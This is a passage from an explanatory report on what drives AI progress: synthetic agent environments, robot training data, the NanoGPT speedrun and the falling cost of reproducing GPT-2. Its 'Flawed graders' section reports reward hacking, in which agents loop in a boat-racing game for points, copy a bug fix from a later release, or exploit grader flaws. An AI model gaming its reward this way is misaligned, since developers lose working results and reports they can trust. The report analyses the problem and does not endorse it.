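Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, tested a much wider range. As the number of environments rose from 0 to 1,978, the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, more slowly after 500. Half of the total gain came from one test, web search, which rose from 7% to 47%. The starting score matches the average of the unmodified Qwen3-8B model, whereas the trained models had first imitated 40,000 attempts by a stronger model, so the environments may not account for the whole gain. *Agent-World* claims in its abstract that the finished models beat strong proprietary ones, but they remain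 well behind on the three main tool-use benchmarks. On one of them, the larger Agent-World model scored 13.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 53.1%.

Varying other parts of the setup may also help. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Most earlier work kept the harness fixed.

### Flawed graders

Agents learn whatever earns the reward, including ways to cheat. In a boat-racing game that OpenAI ran through Universe, an agent found it could score more by circling to hit the same targets than by finishing the race. Barber and Denain's interviewees called such reward hacking a top concern. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug may look up the fix in a later version of the project.

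Rare cheating can become common in training. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 1% of attempts and exploits a flaw in the grader in 2%. Both behaviors earn the same reward, so training tends to make both more frequent while keeping their ratio the same. The model could end up with a perfect score while cheating two times out of three. More compute only speeds this up, so a reliable grader can be more valuable than many extra tasks.

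### How much software can make for itself

In late 2025, Zeng and colleagues found that leading language models could not build good environments without human help. The models wrote ambiguous instructions and unreliable graders, and seldom used problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, a program can create an integration problem by differentiating a known function, which then serves as the answer.

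Other developers were already generating environments in bulk. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) found that the technical reports for five model families, including Qwen3 and Kimi K2, put synthetic data at the center of agent training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model that helped generate tasks but solved only 12% of a sample of 50 of them, while the best competing model solved 62%. This shows that a model can help make tasks that are too hard for it. Training on such tasks alone improved scores on three outside benchmarks.

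Quality control has also become more automated. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a process in which one agent builds a task and removes clues to the solution, several others attempt it, and another inspects the results for errors and ways to cheat. Some of these environments still depend on people because they start from failures that employees reported.

Generating more environments does not guarantee better agents. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 generated environments for shopping, finance, travel and other everyday tasks. When Dong and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained on them, it outperformed Qwen3-8B on one of three benchmarks but not on the other two. They were testing a competitor's method, but the problem they blame, the quality and variety of the environments, is a real one. Their own agents gathered real data from the web and wrote tools to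 use it. The researchers kept any tool that passed more than half of its tests, which seems a low standard when agents can exploit mistakes in it.

All these environments are programs, so their rules are fully specified. A learned world model instead predicts what would happen. DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict the parts of a game that mattered for choosing a move, but it still had to play the actual game to learn this. Chen and colleagues trained a language model on recordings of agents at work to predict the next page and the reward in words. Agents that practiced only on these predictions matched agents trained in the real environments. Agents that then continued training in the real environment did over 40% better than agents trained there from scratch, while using less than a tenth of the real data.

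Dong and colleagues report worse results for a model trained in simulations of this kind. On a benchmark of tool use it scored 23.9%, compared with 40.4% for Qwen3-8B. One possible reason is that prediction errors accumulate. If each predicted step is right with probability 1 − ε, a sequence of n steps is entirely right with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With a 1% error rate, 61% of 50-step sequences contain no mistake. With a 5% error rate, only 8% do.

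Software can supply nearly unlimited practice where the rules are known. It can also copy a shop's website, but it can't show how customers will respond to a new price. A world model can make good guesses from past sales, but someone still has to change the price and measure the sales that follow.

Machine-learning research is unusual because software can set the task and score it. A training run can show whether a new optimizer works without anyone observing the outside world. The company Prime Intellect already offers payment for such environments, including one based on a contest to train a small language model quickly. But every score requires a training run, so an agent that made 64 attempts at one task, each using eight GPUs for a day, would use 12,288 GPU-hours.

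## Robot data and whether embodied learning waits for it

Simulators imitate wet glasses and crumpled shirts poorly, so developers train most robot arms on recordings of real movements. Few such recordings existed until recently, and many roboticists blame this shortage for their field's slow progress.

### What a robot learns from

A robot's policy is the program that chooses its movements. *π0.5* (2025) describes a policy that the company Physical Intelligence built for robots with two arms on a wheeled base. The policy takes in camera images, the current positions of the joints and an instruction such as "place the dishes in the sink." It outputs 18 or 19 numbers fifty times a second to set targets for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels. An hour of movement therefore requires over three million numbers.

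Most robot policies learn by imitation. As Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* explains, the policy receives the images and joint positions from one moment in a recording of a robot controlled by a person, and learns to predict what the robot did next. Language models learn to predict the next word in much the same way, but people had already written the text for other reasons. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text existed. Nobody had a similar reason to record motor commands, and no general-purpose household robots existed to record.

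### The 100,000-year gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of remote-controlled robot recordings he knew of held about one year of data and took a little under a year to collect. At that rate, he concludes, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

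Goldberg gives no token count or reading speed, but plausible values reproduce his figure. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and 300 words per minute. The biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, and 20 trillion would take

20 × 10¹² / (1.3 × 300) ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁰ minutes ≈ 97,500 years

of reading day and night. The one year of robot data is also about right. Physical Intelligence trained its first model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of recordings, according to It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, and a year has 8,766 hours.

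The comparison between the two is more doubtful. It assumes that an hour of robot movement is worth an hour of reading, that robots need as much data as language models do, that only robot recordings count, and that people will keep collecting them at the same rate.

It Can Think, a robotics newsletter, makes different assumptions. It supposes that a robot records ten useful tokens per second and needs 2 trillion, as many as Meta's Llama 2 had:

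2 × 10¹² / (10 × 31.6 million seconds per year) ≈ 6,300 robot-years

Allowing for idle time and rounding up gives 70,000 robot-years, which a fleet of 1,000 robots could collect in 70 years. If simulation and human video each cut the need for robot data tenfold, the time falls to 0.7 years, at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars. Both savings are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that robots learn different things from simulation and video.

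Robot data collection has sped up. In November 2025 the startup Generalist claimed to be adding over 10,000 hours a week, or about 60 years of recordings per year (Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*). At that rate, closing Goldberg's gap would still take about 1,700 years, though Generalist said its collection was accelerating.

Hours alone are also a poor measure of how useful robot data is. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages. Those recordings are useful for handling packages, but a robot would learn little about cooking from them.

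### Four ways to collect data

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot through a task by remote control. The recordings match what the robot can physically do, but every hour of data takes an hour of both the robot's and the person's time. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so they tend to work slowly and clumsily. Collecting the 720 hours of demonstrations for *MolmoAct2* (2026) took two months. China has larger operations, with more than 70 training grounds running by the end of June 2026. One in Beijing, with over 150 robots, has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to customers, according to Global Times' *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (2026).

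People can collect robot training data without a robot by using a hand-held gripper with a camera attached. They do the task directly, and software works out the gripper's path from the video. Xiaomi (2026) says it collected 100,000 hours this way in more than 1,700 settings. The software can lose track of the gripper's position in places with little visual texture, and a policy trained on this data still has to adapt to a real arm.

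Filming people's own hands is easier still. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* reports that the startup Shift offered New Yorkers free apartment cleaning so it could sell footage from cameras in the cleaners' caps. Dyna Robotics (2026) says it has trained a model on over a million hours of human video. But O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, points out that video doesn't record touch, joint forces or the limits of a particular robot's motors. Recording head and hand positions along with the video makes the movements easier to convert for a robot, but it doesn't capture the forces.

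Simulation can produce data without a robot or a person for each recording. It reproduces physical contact poorly, because friction and small deformations are hard to measure and model. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) and *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) give the sizes of two widely used older collections, DROID and Open X-Embodiment. Newer ones are much larger, mostly because they record people:

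| Collection | Size | What it records | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment, 2023 | Over 1 million episodes | 22 kinds of robot | *Data Scaling Laws* |
| DROID, 2024 | 95,000 episodes, 500 hours | One kind of robot arm | *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* |
| π0's training data, 2024 | About 10,000 hours | Robots | It Can Think |
| GEN-0's training data, 2025 | 270,000 hours | People wearing recording devices | Generalist |
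| ABC-130K, by 2026 | 3,500 hours | Robots | Understanding AI |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1's training data, 2026 | 100,000 hours, plus over 7,200 from robots | Hand-held grippers | Xiaomi |
| DYNA-2's training data, 2026 | Over 1 million hours | Human video | Dyna Robotics |
| NVIDIA's Human-1M, 2026 | 1 million hours, 100,000 of them public | Human video with head and hand tracking | O’Shei |

The figures of 100,000 hours or more come from the companies themselves. In September 2026, ABC-130K was the largest open dataset of robots at work, and it was about a third the size of the private dataset Physical Intelligence had two years earlier.

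### Whether more data makes better robots

*Data Scaling Laws* tested the effect of variety by training robot arms to pour water and to place a computer mouse on a pad. The experimenters recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each. They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these pairs of place and object, using the same learning method every time, and tested them in eight new places with new objects. The shortfall from a perfect score followed a rough power law, with constants β and a:

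1 − score ≈ β × (number of pairs)⁻ᵃ

New places and objects helped far more than extra demonstrations with the old ones. With 50 demonstrations for each of 32 place-object pairs, the robot succeeded in 85% of trials at pouring and 92.5% at placing the mouse. The same method achieved 87.5% at folding towels and 90% at unplugging a charger, and four people collected the data for both tasks in one afternoon.

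An afternoon is far shorter than 100,000 years, but each policy does only one task. Removing the last errors also takes much more data. For the mouse task, the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, 37 times the number that gave a score of about 0.93.

Besides the robot recordings, the policy also needed a vision network that had already trained on a large collection of ordinary images. When the experimenters started that network from random values instead, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. The same robot recordings would probably have been of little use in 2012.

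Physical Intelligence ran a similar test on household chores. It varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while giving each model the same number of distinct samples. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations, and the model trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on the test homes themselves. The company also tested its full policy in three real homes absent from the training data. It reports consistent success over ten trials per task at jobs such as putting dishes in the sink, which took two to five minutes. Here too, performance was much worse without the other training data, which included web images and recordings from other kinds of robot.

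In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) pretrained versions of a model on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video, then trained each version on the same robot demonstrations, at most 100 per task. The robot had hands with 22 independent joint movements, and its five tasks included sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. Average task completion rose from 0.30 with the least video to 0.71 with the most, or by about 0.1 for each doubling. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cautions that some of this gain may depend on how closely the robot's hands resemble human ones.

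Startups report even better results from their own tests. In Generalist's *GEN-1*, the average success rate on several tasks is 19% for a model without pretraining, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for the newer GEN-1. The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pretraining, because the 19% model has the same design as GEN-0. The rise to 99% is much weaker evidence for the effect of more data, because GEN-1 had about twice as much data but also more compute, a better training method and practice by trial and error. Dyna Robotics says that more pretraining alone raised success on precise manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%.

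Xiaomi's success rate in unfamiliar places rose from about 25% to 75% as it added data, according to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*. ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) gives the company's results on four tasks with under 10 and under 40 hours of demonstrations per task. The average success rate rose from 75% to 85% with the larger amount, but success at refilling a printer fell from 70% to 60%. The individual task scores are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten trials each. With so few trials, one unlucky attempt could explain the drop.

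### Engineering, hands and reliability

At a robotics conference in May 2025, six researchers debated whether data would solve robotics. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents their arguments. Some business leaders think it will soon. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang are among those who expect the approach behind chatbots to produce, within a few years, humanoid robots that can do surgery or factory work. The scaling results above support the direction of this view more than its timetable.

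Goldberg agrees that general learning methods will eventually work best, but he doubts that the public or investors will wait that long. He would combine them with older engineering, which uses separate, individually testable modules for geometry, motion planning and control. Robots built this way could do narrow jobs now and collect data as they work. His examples are Ambi's package sorters and Waymo's taxis. He has a stake in Ambi, but its machines do enough useful work to justify their cost.

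This plan would also avoid what Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, calls a chicken-and-egg problem, in which robots need data to become useful but must be useful before they can collect data at work. However, working robots mostly repeat the same few movements, and in the experiments above, repetition added little. Goldberg hopes that companies can move from each job to a related one, as Ambi did from sorting packages to stacking them.

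Better data can't make up for a robot hand that lacks the necessary joints or sensors. In The Investor's Podcast's *TECH010* (2025), Goldberg stresses the importance of touch and says that tying shoelaces is still too complex for robots. Even Generalist, which announced in 2025 that robotics was "no longer limited by data," had to design new hardware for GEN-1 and concedes that success rates on some tasks remain below 99%.

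Even a 99% success rate may be too low, because errors compound over a job with many steps. Ambi's sorters still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person has to help.

### Why robot experiments are slow

Suppose that an AI system invents a training method that raises a robot's success rate from 80% to 85%. With 40 trials of each method, the standard error of the difference is 9 points, so the improvement would be invisible. Detecting it reliably takes about 900 trials of each. At three minutes per trial, including putting everything back in place, that comes to

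1,800 × 3 minutes = 90 hours

on one robot. Writing the code faster doesn't shorten this. A hundred robots would finish in about an hour, but someone has to buy them, find space for them, reset the objects and repair whatever breaks. The experiments in *Data Scaling Laws* took more than 15,000 real trials.

High reliability takes even longer to demonstrate. Generalist shows a robot folding 86 T-shirts in a row, but a robot that failed on 3% of shirts would have about a 7% chance of doing that. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a thousand, a robot has to complete about 3,000 trials without a failure. For a five-minute household chore, that would take more than ten days of continuous work.

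Researchers could avoid many robot trials if they could predict a policy's success from its errors on stored recordings. The evidence conflicts. In *EgoScale*, Zheng and colleagues found that prediction error on human recordings closely tracked robot performance, while *Data Scaling Laws* reports that prediction error often failed to match real performance. The policies compared in *EgoScale* differed only in how much video they had trained on, so prediction error may not track performance across different methods. If it doesn't, an automated researcher could screen datasets without a robot but would still need one to compare new methods.

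### How far simulation and human video help

Simulation has replaced most of the physical practice in teaching robots to walk. The company Figure trained a simulated humanoid over millions of attempts, gathering what it called years of demonstrations in a few hours. The resulting policy worked on the real robot. Developers often vary friction and other physical properties at random during such training, so that the real values are likely to fall within the range the policy was trained on.

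Simulation has made some progress with handling objects too. The Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated recordings in 94,200 environments and trained a policy on them with no real data. *MolmoB0T* (2026) reports that the policy succeeded in 79.2% of real-world tests that required it to move objects, more than twice the rate of a version of π0.5 adapted to DROID's robot. The developers used only rigid objects and objects with hinges or sliding parts, which simulators handle well. They left out cloth, liquids and fitting one part tightly into another.

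Human video greatly reduces the hours of robot data a model needs but hasn't eliminated them. Between pretraining and the final demonstrations, Zheng and colleagues added 50 hours of human recordings matched to the robot's cameras and only 4 hours from the robot. The model could then learn to fold a shirt from a single new robot demonstration, with success rates of up to 88%, although the matched recordings had already included folding. Generalist says GEN-1 needs about one hour of robot data per task.

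The savings may be smaller for robots that move less like people. *EgoStudy* (2026) notes that differences in movement can limit what transfers even when the hand tracking is accurate. *ActiveScale* (2026) cites a finding that skills can carry over from human video once a model has trained on sufficiently varied robot data, so a model would need some robot recordings before it could use the video at all.

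People could have worn cameras while they cooked and cleaned many years ago, but the footage would have been of little use to robots because someone would have had to mark the hand positions and describe the actions. Zheng and colleagues used existing programs to track hands in most of their 20,854 hours of video, and Xiaomi used an AI model to describe its 100,000 hours of recordings in about two weeks. Better software came before the large collections of this kind of data and helped make them worth gathering.

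## Advances made without new hardware or data

Robot developers know they are short of recordings. In other parts of machine learning, a few people have kept the data or the chips fixed and changed only the ideas.

Andrej Karpathy did this in 2022 with the network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It had about 1,000 neurons and 9,760 parameters, and it learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size. His copy of the network misread 4.09% of 2,007 test images, compared with 5.00% for the original. He then added later ideas one after another:

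| Change, added to those above it | Test error |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 method | 4.09% |
| Loss function now standard for classification | 4.38% |
| AdamW, a newer optimizer | 3.59% |
| Shifting training images by up to one pixel | 2.19% |
| Dropout, and ReLU in place of tanh | 1.59% |

Together, the changes cut the number of mistakes from 82 to 32, about 60%. The last step's effect is less certain than the total reduction, because it removed 11 mistakes and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 9.

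Karpathy also trained the old and new versions on 50,000 images, which gives the kind of mixed comparison that nobody made for AlexNet:

| | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 method | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Later methods | 1.59% | 1.25% |

Training on nearly seven times as much data removed a third of the errors, while applying later methods to the original data removed almost twice as many. The larger dataset would also have been hard to use in 1989, because Karpathy's 100 passes through it would have taken the workstation about three months. Training with the later methods on the original data would have taken nearly 12 days on the same machine.

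Karpathy tried several other modern techniques, including a tiny transformer, but none helped much. Many later inventions, such as residual connections, matter mainly in larger networks, and he concluded that a time traveler to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer. He also knew in advance which ideas had worked. A researcher in 1989 would have had to find them by trial and error, and 20 experiments of 12 days each would have taken eight months on one machine.

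### Six larger changes

Karpathy's changes were all refinements. Larger advances are harder to rerun, but the resources used in their first convincing demonstrations show which shortages of hardware or data could have delayed each one.

| Advance | Size of change | Newest input it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 1986 | Part of a new approach across the field | None; a computer from the 1960s would do |
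| Residual connections, 2015 | Architecture | Graphics cards of about 2012 |
| Transformer, 2017 | Architecture | Translation data from 2014 |
| Diffusion models, 2020 | New approach within image generation | Graphics cards of about 2015 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, 2022 | Refinement | A very large pretrained language model |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, 2024–25 | Between a refinement and an architecture | A capable pretrained language model |

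In the 1986 paper that made backpropagation well known, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams taught a network to tell whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetric. It had 17 parameters and went through all 64 possible rows 1,425 times. At six operations per parameter, that takes

6 × 17 × 64 × 1,425 ≈ 9.3 million FLOP

which the fastest computer of 1964 could have done in well under a minute.

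Residual connections solved a problem that people could see only in deep networks. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that an ordinary 34-layer network did worse than an 18-layer one, even on its training images, so overfitting could not be the reason. With residual connections, the deeper network did better. They saw the same effect on CIFAR-10, a 2009 dataset of tiny photographs, using two graphics cards. Batch normalization and better starting values had only recently made networks this deep trainable, so the advance depended mostly on earlier ideas rather than on new hardware or data.

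The transformer needed little hardware or data. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google trained the basic version in 12 hours on eight Nvidia P100 cards, and a larger version in three and a half days. The basic version had 65 million parameters, slightly more than AlexNet. For English to German, they used 4.5 million sentence pairs from a 2014 translation contest. The basic version scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while Google's earlier recurrent system scored 24.6 with an estimated seven times the compute. Eight P100s had about 24 times the peak speed of the two cards used for AlexNet in 2012, so those older cards would have taken 12 days to train the basic version if they had run at the same fraction of their peak speed.

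Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer with parallel chips in mind, but such chips had been on sale for years. The attention mechanism, the optimizer, residual connections and the normalization method were all three years old or less. (The transformer's advantage over recurrent networks also grows with compute, so a small test in 2012 would have undersold it.)

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. Training mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε and asks the network to predict the noise:

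xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the basic idea in 2015, but the images it produced were unimpressive. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel got excellent results with a simpler loss and a better network. Their CIFAR-10 model trained in under 11 hours on hardware they compared to eight of Nvidia's 2017 data-center cards. Eight good cards from 2015 could probably have done it in a few days, so most of the five-year delay seems to have come from a shortage of ideas. Programs that generate images from text came later and also needed hundreds of millions of captioned images.

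The last two advances depended on an input that had only recently become available. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user shows a language model a few problems with the reasoning written out, and the model writes its own reasoning before it answers. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google raised the score of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on grade-school math problems by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. The same prompt slightly lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter version. Although a person can write the examples in an afternoon, training PaLM took about five million times as much compute as training AlexNet.

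Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models, has a similar history. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues tried a simple version on a 6-billion-parameter model. The model solved 10.7% of grade-school math problems after this training, compared with 5.8% after training to give answers directly. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied the idea to a far stronger model and raised its score on a hard high-school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. The reinforcement learning took about 100,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for training the original model.

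Only people who already had such a model could make these discoveries, but they needed no new hardware. A pretrained model is thus itself an input, made from earlier data and compute. Once it exists, a good deal of progress can come from ideas alone.

The list is biased because it contains only successes, and someone else might choose six different ones. One of the six, backpropagation, was part of a field-wide change, but people were not convinced by it until decades later, when there was enough data and compute.

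### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest, provides a cleaner record of smaller ideas because its rules fix most of the inputs. Entrants train a language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100s, using a fixed stream of web text (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on text outside the training set, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among 27 equally likely tokens. Entrants must repeat the run enough times to show that they did not reach the target by luck.

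The starting point in May 2024 was a program by Karpathy and others that took 45 minutes and used 10 billion tokens. By early 2025 entrants needed about 3 minutes and 0.73 billion tokens, so most of the gain came from learning more from each token. Three Yale students cut the record to 81.2 seconds in May 2026, according to one of them, who blogs as djdumpling. That is 33 times as fast as the original program.

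The best-known idea to come out of the contest is the Muon optimizer. Ordinary gradient descent takes large steps in a few directions and tiny steps in the rest. Muon treats a layer's whole update as a matrix and makes the steps about equally large in every direction. The exact calculation would have been too slow, Jordan writes, so Muon approximates it by applying a polynomial five times to the size s of each direction:

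s ← 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

In the Muon optimizer, an update direction of size 0.1 grows to 0.34, then to 0.99, and then stays between roughly 0.7 and 1.1. The procedure consists of matrix multiplications in 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does very quickly. Muon made each token about 1.5 times as useful and added less than 2% to the running time. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, have since adopted it.

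Most of the speedup came from ideas that already existed. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the first 77 records by origin, with an AI model's help. Imported techniques made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of earlier work 3.0 times and inventions 1.6 times. Muon accounts for a factor of about 1.26 of that last figure. Inventions became more common as entrants used up the published literature, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of the later ones. (Four records credit an AI agent along with a person.)

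Newcomers could contribute to the NanoGPT speedrun because experiments were short and the score was clear. One person, who had spent six months looking at language models in their spare time, found most of the improvements that cut the record from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds in 2025. Their post, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, gives rough savings for each change, which add up to about 19 seconds for changes to the learning method and about 9 seconds for changes to the engineering.

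Entrants could use new software, so the inputs were not completely fixed. One early record came from upgrading PyTorch, and another used a newly released tool for writing attention patterns to cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. Entrants also learned to exploit the H100, including its 8-bit arithmetic. In one case, the program unexpectedly ran noticeably faster with 56 or 72 parameters of one type than with 64, probably because of how the chips fetch them from memory.

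The record-setting programs were closely fitted to their chips. When *TrainBridge* (2026) moved 27 of them to another kind of accelerator, they took 4.0 times as long on average. Tuning reduced this to 2.0 times. The second chip may be slower, but software fit evidently caused about half of the original gap.

A newer contest suggests that large gains on fixed hardware are also possible outside language modeling. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes the contest, which uses models that learn from databases of linked tables. On a single Nvidia H200, the time to reach a target accuracy fell from 41 minutes 20 seconds to just over 5 minutes. The new program passed the target by its first test, after 100 updates, while the original needed about 10,500. Testing took up 60% of the recorded time, so the contest is no longer a good measure of training speed.

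### How fast the methods improved

Hans Gundlach, an author of an MIT study of algorithmic progress, checked its results against the speedrun in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. He estimates that methods for training a model of this kind became about 1.6 times as efficient each year from 2019 to 2026. The MIT study had found nearly the same rate for small training runs from 2012 to 2023.

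The yearly rate depends heavily on the choice of dates. A rate of 1.6-fold per year over seven years gives a total gain of about 27-fold, but the contest produced its gains between May 2024 and March 2026, a pace of about 6.5-fold per year. The slower rate makes sense if entrants were mostly catching up on ideas that others had published since 2019, and METR's sorting supports this for the early records. Even so, for 2019 to 2023, which both methods cover, the speedrun implies a 6.8-fold gain and the MIT experiments only 2.9-fold.

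Nearly all of the speedup came from doing fewer calculations. Gundlach, who had AI models estimate the FLOP used by each record, attributes only a factor of 1.1 to everything else, such as keeping the chips busier. This must be a net figure, because the PyTorch upgrade and a switch to 16-bit numbers together gave a factor of about 1.15. Later changes probably used the chips less efficiently and canceled some of that gain.

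The starting program was also well optimized before the contest began. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such optimization is easy to overlook in the wider field. As chips get faster and companies connect more of them, engineers have to work hard just to keep using the same share of peak speed, so that share alone doesn't show their progress. Engineers have much less of this work to do on eight unchanging H100s.

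Gundlach found no idea in the contest whose benefit clearly grows with the size of the training run. This may reflect the contest more than ideas in general, since a method that helps only in larger runs can't win it.

### When the rules change

The Yale students' failed attempts show the contest selecting ideas. They tried several newer optimizers that keep long-term averages of past updates. One of these averages gives 0.9999 of its weight to the past at each step. After the 1,440 steps of a speedrun, it has absorbed only

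1 − 0.9999¹⁴⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

of the information it is designed to hold. Such an optimizer might do well in a run of 100,000 steps, but it loses here. The students also tried lengthening the passages of text during training, which should have saved about 3 seconds. Each change of length forced the software to recompile the program, and that took longer than the time saved.

Their successful idea removes from each attention layer's output some of the information the network already has. Each part of the layer learns how much to remove. The idea required changing about 15 lines of code and no recompiling. djdumpling concludes that a replacement has to beat a component that people have tuned for months, while an addition only has to be better than nothing. If so, a mature contest favors additions to the current design over alternatives to it. Jordan's rules allow a completely different kind of network,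 and someone has built a recurrent version, but transformers hold all the records.

The NanoGPT Slowrun instead fixes the training text at 100 million tokens and relaxes the time limit. The company that organizes it, Q Labs, says this changes which algorithms are promising. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, working together, did as well as a standard model would with a billion tokens. Together, the ten models have 180 parameters for every token of text, compared with about one for every six tokens in the early 2025 speedrun.

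Averaging several models is an old technique, and AlexNet's makers used it in 2012. It helps because different models make partly different mistakes. If k models make independent errors, the average has an expected squared error of

B + V / k

where V is the part that varies from model to model and B is the part they share. With ten models, nine-tenths of V disappears. A speedrun entrant who trained ten models one after another would have about 8 seconds for each, so nobody does it.

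*Pre-training under infinite compute* reports a similar result from controlled experiments with 200 million tokens. Combining larger models, repeated passes over the data, stronger penalties on large parameters and averaging the outputs of several models matched the standard method with 5.17 times less data. The experimenters then trained a single model, one-eighth the size of the averaged group, to imitate the group, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

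The two contests give more direct evidence than most of the history behind the hardware lottery that constraints select which ideas succeed. Both involve small language models trained on web text, and neither depended on a new invention. The organizers limited different resources, and different methods won. The comparison is imperfect because different people entered, and the Slowrun uses far more compute to save data. But the contests show how averaging performs under different conditions, while Hooker has to guess how ideas that never got suitable hardware would have performed with it.

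### The falling cost of GPT-2

Outside such contests, chips, data and methods usually improve together. The cost of training a model to match GPT-2 fell about 600-fold between 2019 and January 2026, according to figures from Karpathy quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 TPU v3 units for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. Karpathy's nanochat program got a slightly better average score on 22 tests after 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73.

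Published figures allow a rough split. Each $8 unit was a board of four chips with a peak of about 420 trillion FLOP per second. An H100's peak is about 989 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic. OpenAI never published GPT-2's training length, but Karpathy puts it at about 100 billion tokens, which with 1.56 billion parameters gives

6 × 1.56 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The nanochat run used 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, according to the program's documentation on Mintlify.

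| | 2019 | 2026 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP bought per dollar | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6.3-fold |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 12% | 50% | 4.3-fold |
| FLOP used in training | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 22-fold |

The three savings multiply to about 590. Cheaper chips explain the first. Software explains most of the second, but newer hardware also contributed, because nanochat ran some of its computation in 8-bit arithmetic, which the 2019 chips did not support.

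The split between the second and third savings depends on the guess about how long GPT-2 was trained. If OpenAI trained it on 50 billion tokens, the two savings become 8.7-fold and 11-fold, and their product stays the same.

The 22-fold saving in calculations came from changes in both data and method, and these figures don't show how much each contributed. Gundlach notes that Karpathy had already matched GPT-2 on one test in 2024 with fewer than 30 billion tokens of carefully filtered web text. That cut the training text by more than two-thirds, but partly through a change in method, since Karpathy avoided going over the same pages many times. His 2024 run cost $672 and used eight H100s, the same hardware as the later $73 run, so the further ninefold drop in cost came mostly from better methods and software, and slightly from lower rental prices.

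By the same arithmetic, running the 2026 recipe on the 2019 hardware would have cost about $2,000 at GPT-2's chip utilization, or about $460 at nanochat's. OpenAI could have saved at least $41,000 in 2019 with the recipe and the filtered text.

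## How the value of an idea depends on the compute behind it

The savings on GPT-2 apply to one model size. The same improvements might save far more, or nothing, on a model a thousand times larger.

### A gain that changes with compute

Researchers often give the compute-equivalent gain of a new method as a single number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function instead. If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new method reaches the same level with

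C / f(C)

so f(C) = 10 means that the new method needs a tenth of the compute.

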